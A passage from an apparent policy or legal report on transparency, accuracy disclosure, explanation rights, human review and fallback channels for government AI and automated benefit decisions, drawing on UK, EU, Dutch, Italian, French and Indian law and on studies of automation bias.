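For now, the UK relies on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing an algorithmic tool in a public record on GOV.UK. The government first published it in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that departments must use it. Anyone can read the records, but the standard does not require a department to tell a claimant that it used a tool on her case.

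DWP published its first record on 10 February 2025, a year after the announcement. Twelve days earlier, someone had asked it for a list of the tools it planned to register. DWP refused because it wanted to choose when to publish the information. In September the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, ordered DWP to release the list. The ICO's *Decision notice IC-373952-J4Z8* (2025) points out that some of the tools were already in use or close to it, and that DWP had set no date for publishing the rest of its records.

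Compliance has improved since then. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI site, counts 125 published records. One covers a tool that helps inspectors decide which MOT garages to visit, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified.

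That target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so it did not cover any they had overlooked. It also left out arm's-length bodies, the separate agencies that run many public services. Neither Home Office asylum tool was in the repository when Open Rights Group's lawyers looked, although the requirement applies from the pilot stage and the Home Office had published an evaluation of its trials in April 2025.

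Publishing a document does not ensure that people can find or use it. Australia has required federal agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

#### Must HMRC confirm that it uses AI?

The standard's exemptions follow freedom of information law. Under UK Government policy, a department should not publish a record of a tool if it could refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists. HMRC tried to refuse in this way in a dispute over research and development tax relief.

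Thomas Elsbury, who runs a business specialising in the relief, asked HMRC in December 2023 how the team checking these claims used large language models. Companies had shown him letters from HMRC with American spellings and arguments that did not fit the facts. HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it because release could harm tax collection. During the Information Commissioner's investigation, HMRC instead refused to confirm or deny that it held the information, and the Commissioner accepted this.

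The First-tier Tribunal allowed Elsbury's appeal in August 2025 in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). The panel compared HMRC's change of position to forcing "the genie back in its bottle". HMRC had produced no evidence that answering yes or no would help fraudsters. The panel also thought HMRC's secrecy reinforced suspicions that officers were using AI, perhaps without permission, which could deter companies from claiming relief they were entitled to.

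The tribunal ordered HMRC to state whether it held the information and either supply it or give its legal grounds for refusing, so HMRC could still withhold the details. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, and the Commissioner did not attend the hearing, so nobody challenged Elsbury's evidence. But a department that wants to keep a tool's existence secret should now expect to have to show what harm disclosure would do.

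### How often the system is wrong

No UK statute requires an agency to publish an error rate, though GDS chose to publish GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy score. Anyone can request an unpublished figure under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the agency may refuse on grounds such as preventing crime. DWP relied on that ground when it released only redacted copies of its data protection assessments for AI, and the Information Commissioner upheld its decision. The requester then appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, as Winson reports in *First Tier Tribunal scrutinises use of AI by DWP*.

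The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state each system's accuracy in the instructions they give to agencies. Under the 2024 text, providers must also put these instructions in the EU's public database, unless the system is used in law enforcement, migration or border control. A benefit claimant could then look up the accuracy figure, but the agency would not have to send it to her. The figure would come from the provider's tests, and the agency's own cases might be harder.

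Published figures can be difficult to interpret. In the Home Office trial, 9% of the AI summaries of asylum interviews were inaccurate. Open Rights Group's lawyers could not find out how the Home Office had measured this, or whether the model had made up facts or summarised them badly. The Home Office appears to have judged the country search tool by asking users how much they trusted it, and 5% were not confident in its accuracy. Users' confidence does not measure accuracy, since officials can be confident in a wrong answer.

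A count of errors can be unhelpful without a total to compare it with. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* covers a dispute over eVisas, the UK's digital records of immigration status. Of about 116,000 reported problems, 81,461 were errors that needed fixing. About 70% of the reports were therefore justified, but this is not the share of all eVisas that are faulty. To estimate one person's risk, the public would need to know how many eVisas exist and how many errors went unreported.

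India's Right to Information Act 2005 lets citizens request information that public authorities hold. In response to a request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, Delhi Police said in 2022 that it treated facial recognition matches with more than 80% similarity as positive. The 80% threshold is a software setting and does not show how often the police matched the wrong person.

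### Why the system reached a particular result

UK public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, as Sales explained to government lawyers. A statute may impose one, as benefits legislation does by entitling claimants to ask DWP for a written statement of its reasons. Courts may also require reasons where fairness demands it. In *Doody*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set the minimum term of a life sentence had to show how he had reached it. Sales also notes that courts are reluctant to accept reasons that an agency supplies only after someone has challenged a decision, which could be a problem if an official acted on a score that nobody can explain.

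EU data protection law goes further when a computer makes the decision alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their personal data.

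The credit agency might meet this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because the customer would not understand either. A benefits agency might tell a claimant, "We stopped your payment because our records show savings of €18,000. We would have continued it if they had shown less than €16,000." She could then check the savings figure against her bank statement.

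The credit agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making that argument must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets.

The ruling also applies to public agencies, but only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA* (2023), the court treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender relied on it heavily. An agency whose officials merely approve scores may therefore owe an explanation too. The ruling does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account, and UK data protection law still uses much of the same wording.

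Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions, because it also applies when an official decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Anyone the decision seriously harms can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to this explanation, and it is unlikely to help many people before the high-risk rules start.

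India's Right to Information Act requires public authorities to give people the reasons for administrative decisions that affect them, even if they do not ask. In Bismillah Bee's case, one sentence would have been enough to tell her that the state's records listed her family as owning a car with a particular registration number. She could then have shown that the car belonged to someone else.

### The rules and code behind the system

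Dutch courts have required the government to publish the assumptions in its software. The authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate the nitrogen that farms and other projects would deposit on protected nature sites, and relied on the results when granting permits. An environmental group challenged some of the permits. In 2017 the Council of State held that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations fully, promptly and without waiting for a request. Without this information, people could not decide whether to appeal, and judges could not check whether the permits were lawful.

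Secrecy was also one reason a court ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that linked data from several agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that nobody could check how the system worked or whether it was biased, and that the legislation did not require the government to tell people it had processed their data. The ruling removed the legal basis for using the model but did not order the government to publish it.

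Italy's Council of State held in April 2019 that an algorithm a public authority uses must be "knowable". Teachers had complained that software had sent them to distant provinces and given the posts they wanted to lower-ranked colleagues. The judges treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form. The authority had to explain it in terms that people could understand, and courts had to be able to review it. In further rulings that December, the court held that suppliers who sell software for official decisions must accept the transparency that comes with public power, so they cannot use confidentiality to keep the software secret.

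In England, a claimant could argue that an agency must publish the rules in its software, just as DWP should have published its waiver policy in K's case. If the agency refuses, she may need a court to order disclosure. Sales suggests that judges could protect a supplier's secrets by letting only a small group see the code, and that they would need experts to explain it, which few people with a disputed benefit could pay for.

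Indian requesters face a similar obstacle, because the Right to Information Act lets authorities withhold trade secrets unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. Authorities may also say they don't have the information. In 2020 the activist Saurav Das asked who had created Aarogya Setu, the government's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, and several official bodies could not tell him. The Central Information Commission, which hears appeals under the Act, called this "extremely preposterous".

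The written instructions that developers give a language model, and the documents it can search, are more useful to publish than its code, which would not show why the model gave a particular answer. Open Rights Group's lawyers saw no good reason for the Home Office not to publish the instructions for its asylum summary tool.

### Do warnings and error rates change what people do?

A published error rate can help someone decide whether an answer is worth checking. Suppose a parent can check an answer by spending an hour on a helpline, which she values at £12. The call would certainly reveal any mistake. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, calling is worthwhile when a wrong answer would cost her more than £120. If it is wrong 30% of the time on questions like hers, the threshold falls to £40. Relying on the 10% average would lead her to check too rarely on the topics where the chatbot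 is weakest.

Experiments show that information about a system's accuracy affects people, although not always in the right way. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people trusted a model more when told it was more accurate, and that seeing how well it performed also changed their trust. A benefit claimant may not learn that an answer was wrong until a debt letter arrives, so she has little experience to check the official figure against.

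The wording of a warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the tool less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. GOV.UK Chat shows its general warning before users have asked anything, so they cannot learn from it which answers to doubt.

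Warnings can also make people distrust good answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, see a language model's advice and then answer again. Some saw a disclaimer, and others saw advice with uncertain passages highlighted or the answer left implicit. These changes reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. None of the participants had a benefit at stake, and claimants might take more care.

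A published error rate, like the chatbot's disclaimer, could later count against a claimant. DWP could argue that she knew, or could have known, that one answer in ten was flawed. She could reply, as with the disclaimer, that a general figure gave her no reason to doubt the answer she received.

A specific warning would be harder for her to argue against. If GDS found that the chatbot often got apprenticeships wrong and put a warning beside those answers, she would know to call DWP, and it would be fairer to expect her to. If GDS knew about the problem and did not warn her, she could argue more strongly that recovering the money was unfair. She would need the test results to make that argument, and if GDS had not published them, she would probably have to make a freedom of information request.

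## What must still work when the AI is wrong or unavailable?

A warning to call DWP is useful only if somebody answers the phone and can put the mistake right. An agency's *fallback* is the human help, other channels and payment rules that protect people when a system is wrong or unavailable. It can take four forms:

1. **Another channel.** People can use a phone line, a counter or a paper form to do what the online service does.
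2. **A human who can change the result.** An official looks at the evidence and has the power to overrule the software.
3. **No adverse action during a dispute.** The agency keeps paying, and does not collect a debt, until it has settled the dispute.
4. **Correction without clawback.** The agency corrects future payments but does not reclaim money that someone received and spent in good faith.

The fourth form protects reliance most directly. Suppose the parent whom GOV.UK Chat misinformed is overpaid £300 a month for 18 months, or £5,400 in total. An adviser she phoned in the second month could have limited the overpayment to £600. Once she has spent the money, a human reviewer will find that the debt is correct, and pausing recovery during the dispute only delays repayment. The fourth form means she does not have to repay the money she spent because she trusted the answer.

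It would not have helped Dhuli Chand, the 102-year-old whose pension stopped because Haryana's records listed him as dead. He had nothing to pay back and needed his pension to continue while officials checked whether he was alive.

### Must there be another way to apply?

French law gives the clearest answer. A March 2021 decree let the government require foreign nationals to apply online for certain residence permits. Lawyers' organisations and migrants' groups challenged it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 3 June 2022.

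The court accepted that the government could make an online service compulsory, as long as people still had normal access to the public service and could effectively exercise their rights. The necessary measures depend on the purpose of the service, the complexity of the procedure, the consequences for users, the design of the tool and the difficulties users may have with it. Someone can lose the right to work because of an error in a residence permit application, and many applicants struggle with online forms. The court therefore required the government to help people who could not manage the online form, and to offer another way of applying to those who still could not use it because of how it was designed or worked. The decree provided for help but not for an alternative, so the court annulled it on that point.

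The court treated the alternative as a condition of making the online service compulsory, so the duty arises when the government designs the service, before any applicant has lost anything. Nobody had to show that an official had promised them a paper form. The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning could apply to an agency that required people to go through a chatbot.

In 2023 the government amended its regulations to include an alternative to the online system. In December 2024 the Défenseur des droits, France's public ombudsman, reported that faults in the online system were still leaving people without valid papers, so the ruling alone did not make the service work.

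UK claimants have a weaker right, because the universal credit regulations require people to claim online unless DWP is willing to accept a claim by phone. DWP does accept phone claims, and according to Hansard, a minister said in June 2026 that claimants who cannot use online services can also get printed letters and help from trained staff. Disabled people can insist on reasonable adjustments under the Equality Act, but for others, access to the phone line depends largely on DWP's policy.

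#### When the system cannot recognise someone

People in India claiming subsidised grain and other benefits often have to prove who they are with a fingerprint through the Aadhaar identity system, but the scanners sometimes fail to read the worn fingers of manual labourers or older people. India's Supreme Court considered this problem in 2018, in a challenge to Aadhaar.

Four of the five judges let the government keep requiring Aadhaar for benefits. The government put the system's accuracy at 99.76%, and the majority thought the faults that excluded people should be repaired rather than the project abandoned. Even at that rate, if 800 million people entitled to subsidised grain each tried to authenticate once, about 1.9 million would fail. The majority recorded the government's undertaking that nobody would lose a benefit because authentication had failed, and said the regulations should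 allow another way to prove identity. Justice Chandrachud dissented, writing that "constitutional guarantees cannot be subject to the vicissitudes of technology".

A shopkeeper may still withhold grain after a failed scan despite an undertaking in court. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied biometric checks in ration shops in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, which introduced them in randomly chosen areas first. Households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less, and the checks alone did not reduce theft from the scheme.

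The court gave more detailed orders in *Pragya Prasun* (2025). Banks and other companies were checking customers' identity online by asking them to blink at a camera, which acid attack survivors with damaged eyes could not do. The judges held that digital access is part of the right to life and personal liberty under Article 21 of the Constitution. Their 20 directions included orders for the authorities to allow alternatives to blinking, keep paper procedures available, and have a human review rejected applications. People in India whom a machine cannot recognise therefore have a stronger claim to another channel than they had after the Aadhaar ruling, though the directions mainly concern disability and identity checks.

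### DWP's online services go down

The UK's other channels faced a large test in November 2026, when the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an intrusion into its systems on the evening of 26 November and took online services down as a precaution. On 28 November it confirmed a deliberate cyber-attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

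The shutdown affected universal credit, the state pension, pension credit, carer's allowance and the main disability benefits, according to Citizens Advice's *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), citing The Independent, reports that 8.4 million universal credit claimants could not reach their online journals, which they use to report changes and exchange messages with staff.

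Regular payments continued. DWP makes about 2.5 million benefit and pension payments a day, and it announced on 27 November that it would make them as normal (DWP, 2026). Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, explained that DWP clears payments several days in advance. Some people still reported missing money, including a carer who told The Guardian that she faced overdraft charges, but DWP did not believe the attack had caused the delays.

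DWP put 600 extra staff on its phone lines from Monday 30 November, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a timeline of press coverage. Universal credit came back online on 2 December, but pensions and personal independence payment, a disability benefit, were still offline that day. Peters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, that access could still be intermittent.

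DWP switched off ordinary online accounts and forms, not AI services, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The outage shows how heavily claimants depend on one digital channel. They would need the same phone lines if an AI system gave wrong answers or had to be withdrawn.

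Besides relying on phone lines, DWP promised not to sanction claimants for failing to do things the attack had prevented, although sanctions it had already processed still applied. It also let people backdate most new claims. The universal credit regulations already allowed this, giving people up to an extra month to claim when the official computer system is down.

Personal independence payment, disability living allowance and attendance allowance cannot be backdated, so people had to claim them by phone. Someone too ill to wait on hold could lose money for every day of delay. Citizens Advice told callers who could not get through to note when they called and how long they waited. Anyone who later disputes a decision will need the kind of record that helped K win her case.

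A longer outage would have put the payments themselves at risk. Self-employed claimants must report their earnings before DWP can work out each award, and DWP insiders told The Guardian that staff might have to process tens of thousands of payments manually. Paying people in advance protects them for a few days, but the agency then needs staff who can calculate and authorise awards without the usual software.

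### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such legislation.

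An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result. The Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

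An agency could be in SCHUFA's position if its officials almost always follow a benefits score. The outcome is less clear when a score only leads to a check, as with the Dutch childcare benefit model. A court would have to decide whether being selected for a check affects someone as seriously as being refused a loan.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced and which took effect in February 2026. They divide the subject as follows:

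- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity.
- Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.
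- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and add to the safeguards.

If software stops a benefit in an EU country and no legislation authorises the decision, the decision is unlawful even if nobody complains. In the UK the same decision may be lawful, provided it uses no sensitive data and the agency offers the Article 22C safeguards. A UK claimant therefore usually has to ask for human review after the payments have stopped.

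Neither version covers the parent who asked GOV.UK Chat a question, because the chatbot gave her an answer about a rule and did not make a decision about her. These articles therefore give her no right to have a human check the answer.

### Will the reviewer just approve the machine's result?

A reviewer with 60 files to close by the end of the day may simply agree with the software. The officer who raised Deanna Amato's Robodebt decided her case less than an hour after leaving a phone message, and repeated the faulty calculation.

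Poland had a similar experience with software that used a short questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Some lacked time, and others worried about having to justify the change to their managers. The low rate could also mean that the software was accurate, but it is hard to believe that it was right more than 99% of the time based on a short questionnaire.

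Experiments can separate the two explanations because the researchers know which results are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but accuracy among the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%.

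Benefits decisions differ from reading scans, and studies of public administration are less discouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to judge cases after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Across three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, they found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find this in the third experiment, with civil servants, and suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

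These results are compatible with the radiology study. Dratsch and colleagues measured how much a wrong suggestion harms a judgement, while the Dutch researchers compared two sources of advice. An official who trusts a computer as much as a respected colleague may still accept many of its mistakes.

Staff can also notice errors in practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike a reviewer who sees only a score, they had other information about the family.

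Reviewing every decision can create more mistakes than it fixes. In an invented example, software decides 10,000 claims and gets 1,000 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong results but also wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. Checking every case fixes 300 mistakes and creates 450, leaving 1,150 wrong results. If the reviewer checks only disputed cases, and 500 people with wrong results and 400 with right ones dispute them, the review fixes 150 mistakes and creates 20. That leaves 870 wrong results, but the 500 people who didn't dispute their wrong results get no help.

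The order in which reviewers see information matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made 199 participants think before accepting AI advice, for example by deciding for themselves first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but participants liked them less. An agency under pressure to clear cases may dislike them too.

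In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that agencies should have to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency could test this before launch by mixing cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the people who oversee high-risk benefits systems to be able to override the output and to be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors.

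### Who bears the loss during a dispute?

If an agency stops payments while a claimant disputes its decision, a correction may come too late to keep the claimant from falling behind on rent. The best-known legal protection against this comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, because someone without money for food cannot wait for a later hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need.

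UK law protects some claimants in this way. People whom DWP finds fit for work can usually receive a basic rate of employment and support allowance while they appeal. Before appealing, though, they had to ask DWP to reconsider, and they were not paid the allowance while they waited. In *Connor* (2020), the High Court held that this disproportionately restricted their access to a court. The ruling concerned one benefit and did not create a general right to payment during disputes.

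German law generally suspends a demand to repay social benefits once the person objects, but an objection does not always stop the agency from cutting a current payment. The law therefore gives more protection to people who have already spent the money than to people who depend on next month's payment.

Data protection law offers another route. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept, someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can require an organisation to restrict use of the data while it checks them. If an EU agency linked a family to another man's car, as Telangana did, the family could try to stop the agency from using the vehicle record against them until it had investigated. The agency might still be able to use the data for an important public interest, and the family would have to know which record was wrong. Article 18 also doesn't help when the error is in the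 software's rules rather than the data.

A pause can also leave the person it protects owing more money. If a benefit continues for six months and the claimant then loses, she may have to repay those six months as well. Without a limit on repayment, cautious people may stop claiming money they are entitled to.

### When the money has already gone

In the UK, the fourth form of fallback depends mainly on DWP's discretion to waive a debt, which it rarely uses. Since April 2025, DWP has generally limited deductions from universal credit to 15% of the standard allowance, which slows repayment but doesn't reduce the debt. Under the European Convention, *Čakarević* protects people for whom repayment would be an excessive burden, but not everyone who spent the money in good faith.

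India's Supreme Court set out a clearer list for public employees. In *Rafiq Masih* (2014), it said that employers should not recover mistaken overpayments from lower-paid staff, from staff who had retired or would retire within a year, or where the overpayments had continued for more than five years. It also protected employees who had done the work of a higher post, and anyone else for whom the harshness of recovery would outweigh the employer's right to the money. A benefit claimant is poorer than most of these employees and could argue that the same reasoning should apply, but the court did not consider benefits.

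An agency can weaken that kind of protection by having people sign an agreement to repay. In *Jagdev Singh* (2016), the same court let a state recover excess pay from a retired judge because he had signed an undertaking to refund it. A benefits agency could similarly require every claimant to agree to repay mistaken payments. A claimant would then know that she might have to return money, but not which payment was wrong.

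DWP could adopt a better rule without new legislation, because section 71ZB already lets it choose whether to recover an overpayment. It could say that it will not normally do so if the claimant reported the relevant facts, an official source told her she was entitled to the money, and she had no reason to suspect a mistake. DWP would still correct her award from the next payment, and officials would still have to consider unusual cases individually. If DWP published the rule, claimants could ask a court to hold it to its own policy, as Mandalia did with the Border Agency's.

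For such a rule to work with a chatbot, DWP would also have to look for the people affected. Once somebody reported a wrong answer about apprenticeships, GDS could search its stored conversations for it, but without benefit records it could not tell DWP which of the users who received that answer had an award to correct. DWP could still message every universal credit claimant with a 17-year-old in their household.
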